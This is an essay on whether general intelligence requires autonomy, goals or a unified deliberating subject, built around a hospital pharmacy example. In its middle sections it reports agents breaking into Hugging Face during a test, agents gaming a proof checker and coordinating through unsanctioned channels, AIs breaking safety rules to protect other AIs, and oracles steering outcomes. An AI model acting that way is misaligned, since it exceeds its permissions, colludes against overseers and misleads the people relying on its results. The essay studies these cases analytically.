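A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argues more fully that general intelligence does need autonomy. We call a response intelligent only relative to a goal, and the intelligence belongs to the system only if the goal does too. In an open environment nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent system has to decide for itself what is worth doing. If a user does this instead, the general intelligence is the user's. The commenter adds that the oracle at Delphi was supposed to have divine purposes of its own, and that it chose to be passive.

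Another commenter there replies that language models already set subgoals and return to them after reaching a dead end. This commenter considers the lack of longer-lasting goals a product choice, since companies want predictable models, and adds that researchers have studied agents that develop their own goals. Engineers may therefore be able to add such goals to language models, but the first commenter can accept this and still say that the models would not be intelligent until then.

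A more damaging objection is that people often do intelligent work for ends that others have chosen. A trainee pharmacist whose supervisor sets every task can still find a dangerous drug interaction that everyone else has missed, and the discovery is hers. She could choose her own tasks, but that ability isn't what makes her good at finding interactions. Although someone has to decide what is worth doing in an open environment, the Leiter Reports argument doesn't show that the same system must both make that decision and solve the resulting problems.

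Quattrociocchi and colleagues instead appeal to history, saying that the original standards for AGI included autonomous goal-directed behaviour, whereas current models lack persistent goals and rely on people to formulate their tasks. But the history is more mixed. Goertzel and Pennachin asked for autonomous self-control, while Legg and Hutter, whom Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite, did not.

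### An oracle's influence on its questioners

Genewein and colleagues also say that, in theory, an AGI does not have to be an agent. A system could have high-level cognitive ability without planning autonomously or pursuing long-term goals, and an oracle might answer questions even at a superhuman level. They also mention "myopic" systems, which optimise only for short-term rewards and might therefore be less likely to seek resources or protect themselves. They still expect the most influential systems to be autonomous agents, because human oversight is slow and costly.

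They caution that an oracle is already a weak agent, whose actions are text, if the world persists from one question to the next. Even an oracle whose only aim was to minimise its future prediction errors would have an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to steer people towards questions with more predictable answers.

Suppose the pharmacy director asks an oracle each month whether saline will run out. If it forecasts a shortage, the wards hoard saline, and a shortage follows 95% of the time. If it forecasts no shortage, the wards order normally, and supplies last 70% of the time. A developer who rewards the oracle for correct forecasts will push it towards forecasting shortages, because those forecasts are right more often. The hospital then has more shortages, although nobody gave the oracle any goal except accuracy.

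The incentive in this example comes from scoring forecasts on events that the forecasts affected. A developer could instead train the oracle to estimate what happened in past months from records that its answers cannot change, so it would gain nothing in training by influencing the wards. Its forecasts might still cause hoarding once the hospital used them, but a printed weather forecast also changes what people do, and we don't conclude that it has an aim. So the caveat shows that careless training can make an oracle, already an agent in the minimal sense, behave like a goal-directed one. To show that every oracle is goal-directed, one would need a reason to think that no training method can avoid this.

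### How Scientist AI would answer questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system designed to avoid autonomy. A world model would generate causal theories that could explain the observed data. A second component would then use those theories to calculate how probable each answer to a question is.

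For example, someone might ask the system whether a saline shortage will last beyond September. The system assigns a probability of 0.6 to the theory that the factory is contaminated and 0.4 to the theory that a shipment is late. The chance of a shortage that long is 0.9 if the factory is contaminated and 0.2 if a shipment is late, so the system answers 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. It does not then order more saline or try to persuade anyone else to.

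In a 2025 paper, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, including Bengio, divide agency into three components, each of which comes in degrees: affordances (the ways a system can act on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. They argue that removing any one of these would eliminate agency, but for safety their design limits the first two while aiming to increase the third. The system can only compute probabilities, and it has no persistent goals or awareness of its own situation. Fornasiere and colleagues treat intelligence as something that agency needs, whereas Conner and the Leiter Reports commenter suggest that general intelligence needs agency.

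*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the Predictor, the part of the system that answers questions. Developers would train it to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given the evidence. The evidence would consist of "epistemically contextualized" statements, which carry information about their standing. For instance, the system would learn that a manufacturer claimed its supplies were safe, without having to treat the claim as true. The training would also be what *AI Safety* (2026) calls consequence-invariant, meaning that it would not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. That kind of reward corrupted the saline forecasts.

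Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training has only a small probability of producing a Predictor whose danger exceeds a set threshold even when people use it with safeguards. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that this pattern is rare among the systems training could start from and that training would not directly reward it. The result depends on that rarity and on assumptions about how training proceeds. A proof of this kind also cannot show how well a working Predictor would handle medicine, law or engineering.

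A counterexample to the capability claim would have to be a working system, and nobody has yet demonstrated one with general intelligence. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, presented the proof in July 2026 as a new mathematical framework. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero described as essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. Scientist AI is therefore still a detailed proposal for a counterexample.

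Even a successful Predictor might end up inside an agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that its guarantees don't prevent this, and *AI Safety* gives an example in which an agent proposes installing a software update and the Predictor estimates the likely consequences. The pharmacy could use the same arrangement. If it worked, the Predictor would have the broad knowledge but no goals, and the agent might be fairly simple. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires agency could still reply that only the whole arrangement can run a pharmacy.

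Keeping the oracle passive may also take more resources. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) compares an oracle whose response depends only on the question with one that can keep information between questions. Suppose the pharmacy adds 100 tokens to its log every hour, and its scaffold sends the whole log to a passive oracle each time. Over a year, the oracle would receive about 3.8 billion tokens. An oracle that kept what it had read would need to receive only 876,000. Summaries would narrow the gap, but Wang proves that retaining information can reduce the resources needed to reach the same quality.

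Wang also points out that a passive oracle's mistake usually requires only another question, while an oracle that acts for itself can do something irreversible and put the goal out of reach. The savings support the engineering claim for some tasks, but they come from memory rather than deliberation.

### Unsanctioned means and self-chosen ends

The commentary conceded that models don't act unprompted, but it was describing models in early 2026. A commenter on Daily Nous made a similar argument at the time. He said that a chatbot that writes that it is enslaved is only imitating text, and that it doesn't ignore its user and start attacking the server it runs on. The second point is less convincing now, because in July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test.

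Genewein and colleagues describe a pattern behind incidents of this kind. People give a group of agents a goal and an automated check on their results. When the usual approaches fail, the agents start to coordinate and try alternatives, sometimes through communication channels that nobody meant them to have, and they find behaviour that the check doesn't catch. The agents pursue the goal they were given by means that nobody approved. If a pharmacy system forged a doctor's signature to keep insulin in stock, the hospital would never have authorised the forgery, but it would still have chosen the goal.

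Genewein and colleagues recount a case study that is harder to classify. A group of agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, but some agents objected. They pointed out the cheating to the others, tried to alert the conference's organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

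The cheating fits the earlier pattern, but the agents who objected had apparently taken on a job nobody had given them. They may have understood the assignment better than the agents who cheated, since the point of proving a conjecture is to find out whether it is true. That explains the boycott less well if the objectors had to abandon their own proofs to join it. In that case, they had formed a new goal in response to a new situation, which Conner thought an oracle could not do.

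*AI Safety* discusses an even clearer departure from assigned goals, in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems. This doesn't seem to serve anything the user asked for. One proposed explanation is that models pick up human drives when they learn to continue human writing. If that is right, a model can pursue a goal that nobody assigned and that it didn't choose for itself. It might protect another model because loyalty is common in the text it learned from, whereas a deliberating agent would have weighed that loyalty against the rules and could defend the result.

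People launched the runs in which the agents cheated and protested, so these cases don't show models starting to act unprompted. But the other half of the concession, that models don't form independent goals, needs qualification, at least if "independent" means that nobody assigned the goals. The word "unprompted" is also less informative as tasks get longer, because a single instruction in January could start a pharmacy system that makes thousands of decisions by December.

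Chen and colleagues can accept all of this, because they claim that intelligence doesn't need autonomy, and an intelligent system that became autonomous wouldn't refute that. A better objection would be that models can solve some kinds of problem only after acquiring goals of their own. The simulated conference doesn't provide an example, since neither the cheating nor the protest proved any of the conjectures.

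## The case that general competence brings goal-directedness

Even if intelligence doesn't by definition require goals, training a system to be good at many things might produce them anyway. In that case, an oracle would be possible in principle, but engineers who tried to build the best one they could would end up with a system that pursues goals. The three main arguments for this are based on competition between designs, the harm inconsistent preferences do to a system that has them, and what a system has to know to reach distant goals.

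### Systems that choose their own data and computations

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will beat tools both commercially and intellectually. The distinction comes from Holden Karnofsky. A tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and shows the result to a user, as Google Maps does with routes, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action.

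The commercial argument is that human review slows the work down. Suppose the pharmacy system drafts an order in one minute and a pharmacist spends nine minutes checking it. Even if drafting were instant, each order would still take nine minutes, so the hospital can save much more time by letting the system place orders itself. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the human players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that from around 2007, the humans' own mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

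Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move toward agents. The commercial pressure to build them is real, but it supports only the engineering claim, because customers may prefer an agent to an equally intelligent oracle for the work it saves them.

Gwern argues that agents will also be better at answering questions, because learning and reasoning involve choices. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to keep computing, when to consult a memory and which examples to learn from. These choices can save a lot of work. Suppose a pharmacy needs to know, to within a tenth of a degree, the temperature between 0 and 100°C at which a drug spoils. Testing samples at random temperatures would take one or two thousand tests, but using each result to choose the next temperature, so that the remaining range halves every time, would take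 ten.

Some tasks are almost impossible to learn from a fixed record. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip an object, so a recording of random movements contains almost no successes. A system that acts on its best guess, sees the result and tries again can improve. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

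Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by choosing to do nothing except communicate. The proof allows the two to be equally good. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. He also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. Those concessions matter because real systems have budgets, a point emphasized in Majumdar's definition. Within a fixed budget, the best agent that engineers find could be worse than the best tool they find.

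The larger problem is that "choosing" requires very little in these examples. The routine that halves the temperature range chooses each test, but it is a few lines of code and stops when the range is small enough. It is an agent in the minimal sense, or at most a goal-directed one with a single narrow goal. A developer could use it to collect data and then train an oracle on the results.

Language models acquired much of their breadth by predicting text that people had collected for them. GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents convincingly after training only on prediction, which Gwern treats as evidence for his side. This does show that a developer can get agent-like behaviour without aiming for it, but it also shows that a system can learn a great deal without choosing its own data or acting on the world.

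### Money pumps

The coherence argument starts from the claim that an agent whose preferences form a cycle can lose money. Suppose the pharmacy system can buy saline from supplier A, B or C, and it prefers whichever of two suppliers is better on at least two of three criteria. From best to worst, the suppliers rank A, B, C on price, B, C, A on speed, and C, A, B on reliability. The system therefore prefers A to B for price and reliability, B to C for price and speed, and C to A for speed and reliability. Each comparison is sensible, but together they form a cycle.

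If the system would always pay more than, say, £1,000 to switch to a supplier it prefers, a broker can exploit the cycle by charging it £1,000 for each such switch.

| Step | Supplier | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C | £10,000 |
| Switch from C to B | B | £9,000 |
| Switch from B to A | A | £8,000 |
| Switch from A to C | C | £7,000 |

The hospital is back with supplier C and has lost £3,000. Philosophers call this arrangement a money pump. The outcome is dominated, meaning another available outcome (keeping C and the full £10,000) was better in one respect and worse in none.

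No assignment of values to the suppliers could produce these preferences, because A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Savage, proved that if a system's preferences have no cycles and meet several other conditions, it behaves as though it were maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The coherence argument combines these theorems with money pumps. According to this argument, competent systems don't waste resources, so they will have coherent preferences and therefore maximise utility, which means they are pursuing a goal.

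The last step is too quick, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every course of events in which the pharmacy system does exactly what it actually did, and 0 to every other. The system maximised this function even though it paid £3,000 to go round in a circle. Karnofsky makes the same observation about Google Maps in a passage that Gwern quotes, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that one can fit a utility function even to a system that acts purely at random.

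A defender of the argument can rule out such functions only by restricting what the utility function may value, for instance to the final supplier and the money left. The pumped system then clearly fails to maximize any permitted function. However, this restriction assumes that the system's preferences concern such outcomes, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove. A defender could plausibly reply that the hospital cares about suppliers and money, so its engineers will train the system to care about them too. But then the goal comes from what the engineers reward, and the coherence argument adds little.

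The earlier step, from avoiding losses to having coherent preferences, also has a gap. The pump worked because the system considered each switch separately. Suppose it knows that the three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the series. It can see that if it switches to A, it will switch again and finish with C and £7,000, so it stops at B with £9,000. It has paid once, for a supplier it prefers to C, so it has avoided a pure loss without having coherent preferences.

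A cleverer broker can still get money out of the system. This time the hospital has supplier A and £10,000, and the broker offers to leave it alone for £1,000. If the system refuses, he will offer B for free, and if it also refuses B, he will offer a free choice between C and A. The system reasons backwards from the last offer. It would choose C over A there, so refusing B would lead to C, and it prefers B to C. Refusing to pay would therefore leave it with B. It prefers A to B by more than £1,000, so it pays, although it could have kept A and all its money by refusing every offer.

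But the system can avoid this loss without giving up its cyclic preferences. At the start, it compares whole courses of action and discards any that would leave it with the same supplier as another but less money. It then picks one of the rest, such as refusing every offer and keeping A, and sticks to it even when the broker finally offers C.

A similar rule protects a system that can't compare some of its options. Suppose it has no ranking between reserving saline for surgery and reserving it for chemotherapy. It might give up 400 bags reserved for surgery to get 300 reserved for chemotherapy, then exchange those for 350 reserved for surgery, and so lose 50 bags. It can prevent this by never accepting anything it ranks below something it has already given up. The theorems assume that a system can rank every pair of options, so they don't apply to this one, yet it avoids dominated outcomes.

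The theorems describe systems that already have coherent preferences, and don't show that other systems must incur losses. To avoid these losses, a system must let an earlier plan or choice constrain a later one, the feature that distinguishes a planning agent. But it can do that with a stored rule and an accurate log, without weighing reasons or deciding that one of its preferences is mistaken.

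The practical pressure toward consistency is even weaker, because a system with inconsistent preferences loses money only if someone offers it the right sequence of trades. Training can correct inconsistencies that hurt the system's performance during training, but it may leave many others in place.

### What a competent agent has to know

Richens and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind, conclude that a system that can reach many different goals must have learned a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use this term for several things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to move the environment from any given state to any other. They are arguing against a view they trace to Rodney Brooks, that a system can respond directly to its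 surroundings and needs no internal model.

Their proof rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always observes the current one.
- The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change.
- Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent has at least two actions to choose from.
- The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and gives an action.
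- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A δ of 0.1 means that it does at least 90% as well as a perfect agent.

Given these assumptions, anyone who can query the agent with different goals can estimate the environment's probabilities, with an error no greater than this:

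|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, and P̂ is the estimate. Suppose an order placed with a certain supplier arrives on time with probability 0.8. If δ is 0.1, the estimate will be within about 0.08 of P when the agent can handle goals with 51 subgoals, and within about 0.03 when it can handle 501. An agent that does only half as well as possible with 51 subgoals still gives an estimate within about 0.11. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a lot about its environment if it keeps up that standard over long sequences.

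The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose the agent places ten orders with the supplier, returning to the same starting conditions each time. It can aim for at most r orders to arrive on time or for more than r, and its choice of action reveals which. When r is 7, a perfect agent aims for "more than 7", which has a 68% chance. When r is 8, it switches to "at most 8", which has a 62% chance. The switch shows, without anyone asking the agent for a number or looking inside it, that its behaviour depends on an on-time probability of about 0.8.

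Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. It also proves that less general agents contain enough information to recover a model.

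Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect at every goal it must reach with its next action, its behaviour reveals nothing definite about how likely its actions are to succeed. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. For example, an agent choosing between two suppliers should pick the first whether their probabilities of delivering on time are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.3 and 0.2. Goals that take several steps require an agent to compare routes, so it matters how likely each step is to succeed.

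This is a strong result about knowledge, but it doesn't show that general competence produces goals. The theorem assumes an agent that is competent at pursuing goals supplied by a user. Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The information has to be in the agent's behaviour as a whole, so the dispatcher and its specialists could satisfy the theorem together even if they shared no memory and no specialist had a complete model.

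The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has a self. The recovered model covers how the environment responds to actions. It needn't include commitments, aims that last from one goal to the next, or a representation of the agent as the one who made an earlier promise. The pharmacy system could use a model of deliveries to work out whether it can release the surgeons' reserve in July without running short, but not whether its promise in May counts against doing so.

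The result even gives some support to people who want to build oracles. Richens and colleagues describe passive oracles as essentially world models, and their method extracts such a model from a competent agent. An engineer could in principle train an agent, extract its model of deliveries and use only the predictions. But the theorem assumes a finite, unchanging environment, which is very different from a hospital where the regulator rewrites the rules in May. Richens and colleagues expect that an agent will have to keep learning as it acts where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance.

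### Whether more capable systems are more coherent

If competence tends to remove inconsistency, more capable systems should look more as if they are pursuing a single goal. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein surveyed people's impressions of this and found the reverse. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes the survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single, consistent set of goals explains their behaviour. Nobody ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence.

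Eleven people's impressions are weak evidence about how minds work. A person's conflicts are also easier to notice than a worm's, because a person does more things that can conflict. But doing more things may be part of the explanation. A commenter on RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* suggests that Google is more capable but less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees. As a system becomes able to do more, it can take on largely unrelated projects, and it may pursue each competently without having one overall goal.

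*The Hot Mess of AI* replaces impressions with a measurement. Hägele and colleagues gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter of individual attempts around that average:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes are entirely inconsistent. Suppose a model writes a program 30 times, and 15 of the programs pass a certain test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.5, the error is 0.5, and bias² and variance are both 0.25. The error-incoherence is therefore 0.5.

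Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. In all these settings, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

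*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that Hägele and colleagues' experiments don't settle their conclusion. Questions that require more reasoning are usually harder, so difficulty could explain the inconsistent errors. The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much less consistent in their errors, which difficulty can't explain. Length might still be a symptom of the inconsistency rather than its cause, since a model that has lost track of the problem may keep going for longer.

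The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors overall, but bias (systematic error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error), meaning that their ability to find the right target improved faster than their ability to follow a reliable path to it.

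These findings count against the idea that competence automatically makes a system consistently pursue one goal, but not against goal-directedness in general, partly because of how the measure works. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that passes 27 times out of 30 scores 0.9, so it is rated more incoherent than one that passes 3 times and scores 0.1, although it is far more reliable. (This can't explain the results for longer tasks, where models were less accurate and still scored higher.) RobertM similarly objects that a model with almost no bias and tiny variance would score close to 1 while hardly ever making a mistake, whereas a rock would be rated perfectly coherent.

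In a reply to RobertM, a member of the paper's team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even this narrower quantity combines failures with different causes and remedies.

The clearer name also makes it easier to see that the measure is very different from continuity of standpoint, because each of the 30 attempts is a separate instance. If 30 pharmacists in separate rooms gave different answers about the saline reserve, they would disagree with each other, but each might keep the same view all year. In their reply, the team acknowledged that they had not studied whether a model's errors are consistent within a single attempt, which is closer to what the surgeons need to know.

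Some of the inconsistency is also easy to remove. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. Before placing an order, the pharmacy could likewise ask ten instances for a quantity and take the average. Averaging wouldn't help after an action that can't be undone, such as discarding a batch of insulin.

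All the language models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 sustained a coordinated effort that doesn't look like random error. One incident can't show how often newer systems behave this way, but it shows that long runs of action don't always become incoherent.

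## The case that judgement needs a deliberating subject

A system can avoid money pumps and predict deliveries without ever deciding what it has reason to do. Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant think that such a system lacks something that judgement requires. If they are right, thinking requires being a subject, so engineers couldn't build a machine that thinks without making it a subject too.

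### Kant's "I think"

Kant claimed in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's thoughts. He meant that thoughts make up one body of knowledge only if a single thinker could call them all their own. Suppose a new rule forbids a substitute for saline, and the cancer ward's orders for May depend on that substitute. Anyone who knows both facts can conclude that the ward will run short. But if one pharmacist knows only about the rule, another knows only about the orders, and they never speak, neither can draw that conclusion, because doing so requires combining both beliefs in one thought.

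Kant called this unity apperception. Metapsychology's review of *Kant's Anatomy of the Intelligent Mind* quotes him describing it as the highest point, to which "even the whole of logic" must be attached. Logic concerns what follows from several claims taken together, so nobody can apply it to claims considered separately.

Kant criticised the rationalist view of the mind held by many German philosophers of his time (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kant*). The "I" in "I think" is the same whatever the thought is about, so we cannot infer from it what the thinker is made of, or that a simple, lasting soul holds the thoughts together. Kant's claim is about the form of judgement, meaning how thoughts must be related for one to follow from others. Evans (2022), in *The Apperception Engine*, accordingly reads Kant as asking what any physical system would have to do to experience a world.

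Kant's condition limits what some systems can do. The dispatcher whose specialists never exchange information will miss every conclusion that depends on combining facts held by two of them. Letting the specialists share information would fix this. But whatever combines the facts doesn't also have to weigh reasons or keep promises, so the case for a deliberating subject needs a further argument, which Kantians usually base on action.

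### Korsgaard's argument from action

The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a person consists only of a brain, a body and a series of related physical and mental events. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Christine Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that no deeper fact makes someone the same person over time, but argues that people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as single, continuing agents.

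1. **One body can do one thing at a time.** Suppose the two halves of your brain disagree and each sends its own orders to your limbs. Because the orders contradict each other, neither half achieves anything.
2. **You therefore have to settle conflicts among your motives.** You have many desires, attachments and ambitions, and you can't act on all of them at once.
3. **Settling conflicts for reasons means treating yourself as one.** When you deliberate, you don't wait to see which desire wins. You choose among your desires as if you were something over and above them, and you choose on a principle that you regard as your own.
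4. **Projects carry this unity into the future.** Careers and friendships take years, and they make sense only if the person who begins them also carries them on. Korsgaard concludes: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

Korsgaard later used the idea of action to support a much larger conclusion, the authority of the moral law. Garnett (2011), in *Practical reason and the unity of agency*, questions two steps in that later argument. The 1989 argument is more modest, and someone could accept it while rejecting the later one.

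Korsgaard's argument about settling conflicts shows that anyone who deliberates must regard herself as one agent, but it doesn't show that choosing well requires deliberation. She allows that the strongest desire may in fact win when someone chooses. Her point is that nobody can see the choice that way while deciding. This is plausible, but it describes how a decision looks to the person making it. If the strongest desire could have produced the same choice, so could a mechanism that has no view of itself.

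A defender could reply that regarding a decision as one's own makes later decisions more consistent with it. That may well be true of people, but it is a causal claim, and it leaves open whether a machine could achieve the same consistency in another way.

### Parfit on unity as a matter of degree

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argued that being the same person over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, which comes in degrees. Suppose a pharmacist promised at 25 to return to her home town's hospital. At 60 she remembers little of that year and shares few of her earlier aims. In Parfit's view, her weak connection to her younger self can make the promise less binding, because at 60 she may count as a later self who didn't make it.

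Korsgaard replies that some connections matter more than others. A belief that someone has examined and endorsed is more fully her own than one she has kept since childhood by default. Drastic change doesn't have to end a person's identity, as long as she brought it about. If a timid man chooses an operation that makes him brave, his life continues, but if a surgeon makes the same change without asking him, the continuity that matters is broken.

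Parfit likens a person to a nation, which is no more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Korsgaard instead compares a person to a state, which exists only when citizens have adopted a way to resolve conflicts, make decisions and plan together. A state's identity has to be more definite than a nation's, because others need to know whom they are dealing with.

The surgeons who rely on the saline reserve have the same need, because they can't schedule operations around a promise that is 60% binding. But a hospital can decide definitively who has to keep which promises, even if the promiser's memories and aims are as loosely connected as Parfit thinks. Competent planning therefore needs definite commitments, and these commitments don't depend on a deep or exact fact about who made them.

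### Copies, parallel instances and rollbacks

Korsgaard was writing about human beings, and software lacks several features she took for granted. The pharmacy system has no single body. It can send hundreds of messages at once, and its instances can give opposite instructions without interfering with each other, at least for a while.

Suppose the pharmacy has 400 bags of saline. One instance promises 250 to the surgeons while another promises 200 to the cancer ward, leaving the pharmacy 50 bags short. The instances are under pressure to act as one because they share the stock, and that pressure applies only to what they share. If the hospital group copies the system to a second hospital with its own stock, the two copies can follow opposite policies all year without obstructing each other. Korsgaard's argument allows for this, because she treats the human body as the basic unit of action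 only given present technology and says that different technology might change the unit.

A system without a single body still has to settle conflicts, but it can do so very simply. A database can refuse any promise that exceeds the remaining stock, so the surgeons' request for 250 bags of saline succeeds and the ward's request fails. The instance that wrote to the database first wins without anything weighing the two requests, much as the strongest desire might win in a person who didn't deliberate. This prevents the shortage of 50 bags, but it might give saline to a routine operation while a patient in danger goes without.

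To do better, something has to compare the requests on their merits, even when nobody has ranked the considerations in advance, as in May. The scaffold could send all the competing claims to one instance, record its ruling and make every other instance follow it. The chosen instance would have to consider the claims together, as Kant's condition requires, and find reasons for ranking them. It wouldn't need to last more than a minute, and it wouldn't need to think of the decision as its own, because it could ask what the hospital should do.

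This part of Korsgaard's argument is the most relevant to general intelligence. An open environment does seem to call for episodes of deliberation, but it is much less clear that the same subject has to be present in all of them. A Kantian could object that somebody must keep the decisions consistent, but judges often follow precedents set by colleagues who died long ago. Because the judges are themselves deliberating people, the comparison supports only the claim that separate episodes can add up to a consistent policy.

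The argument from projects is hardest to apply when engineers restore software to an earlier state. If a fault corrupts the pharmacy's records in June and the engineers restore the whole system from an April backup, the system loses all trace of the promise it made to the surgeons in May. By Korsgaard's standard, this breaks the system's continuity because the change came from outside. She might judge differently if the system had discovered the fault and asked for the restoration, since it matters to her who initiates a change.

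The surgeons would lose their reserve in either case, unless a record of the promise survived elsewhere. If the hospital keeps promises in a separate file, the restored system can read the entry, see that the hospital is committed and hold back the bags. It has a reason to do so even if it regards the promise as somebody else's. The task requires the commitment to survive and keep guiding action, but it doesn't require a continuous standpoint.

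Copying the system in June would create a different problem. Both copies would have the same record of promising the surgeons their saline, so psychological connection couldn't determine which of them should keep the promise. Korsgaard's emphasis on projects gives a better answer, because it implies that the copy still running the first hospital's pharmacy should keep it.

She discusses two similar cases. In one, which she takes from Thomas Nagel, people over thirty are replicated in new matter once a year. She counts such a series as one person, because it can carry out plans and maintain relationships. In the other, several copies of a person exist at the same time, and she doesn't count them as one person because they wouldn't necessarily lead a common life. That leaves open whether copies that do share a project, such as several instances running one pharmacy, would count as one person.

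Only the claim that one body can do one thing at a time depends on having a body. A shared stock or project can replace the body in the rest of the argument, but the argument then supports the unity of whatever carries out the project, which might be one instance, the whole software system or a hospital full of people.

### Commitments that a speaker owns

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models lack the kind of agency Kantians care about. He says moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, which means that its states are about something for the agent itself and not only for those who interpret it. It must also be able to treat its actions as its own. Keshet thinks language models lack both, and concludes that they aren't morally responsible for what they write.

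He illustrates intrinsic intentionality by comparing a person with a thermometer. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, and the number means something only to the people who read it.

Keshet's main evidence about language models is that they calculate a probability for each possible next token and usually pick one at random in proportion to those probabilities. He is right that picking at random isn't the same as choosing. But a developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, so what goes into the probabilities matters more. Keshet says they reflect statistical patterns in text, but that doesn't rule out that the system is also reasoning, just as a description of a chess player's nerve cells doesn't rule out that the player is reasoning.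 He also says that models learn only from correct text and never from their own samples, but developers now also train many reasoning models by having them generate attempts and rewarding the successful ones.

Keshet's best example is a model that says in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, then justifies breaking them in another. He thinks the model cannot reconcile the two statements or treat either as authoritative. This would be a serious failing in a system that made promises to surgeons. But a user can show a model both statements and ask which it stands by, and a scaffold can record the answer for later use. Keshet would say that the recorded answer still isn't the model's own commitment.

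Keshet considers the functionalist view that having a mental state depends only on having the right causal organisation. He replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system owns its statements. If so, a machine could do everything a responsible person does without owning its statements. Ownership in this sense can't limit what a machine can do, so it is hard to turn his argument into one about competence. Keshet claims only that ownership limits responsibility.

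In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) use Kant's distinction between acting in accordance with duty and acting for the sake of duty. They think that current models do only the first. The distinction has the same consequence here, since one pharmacy system might keep the surgeons' reserve because training rewarded it for doing so and another because it had promised, and both would hand over the same bags.

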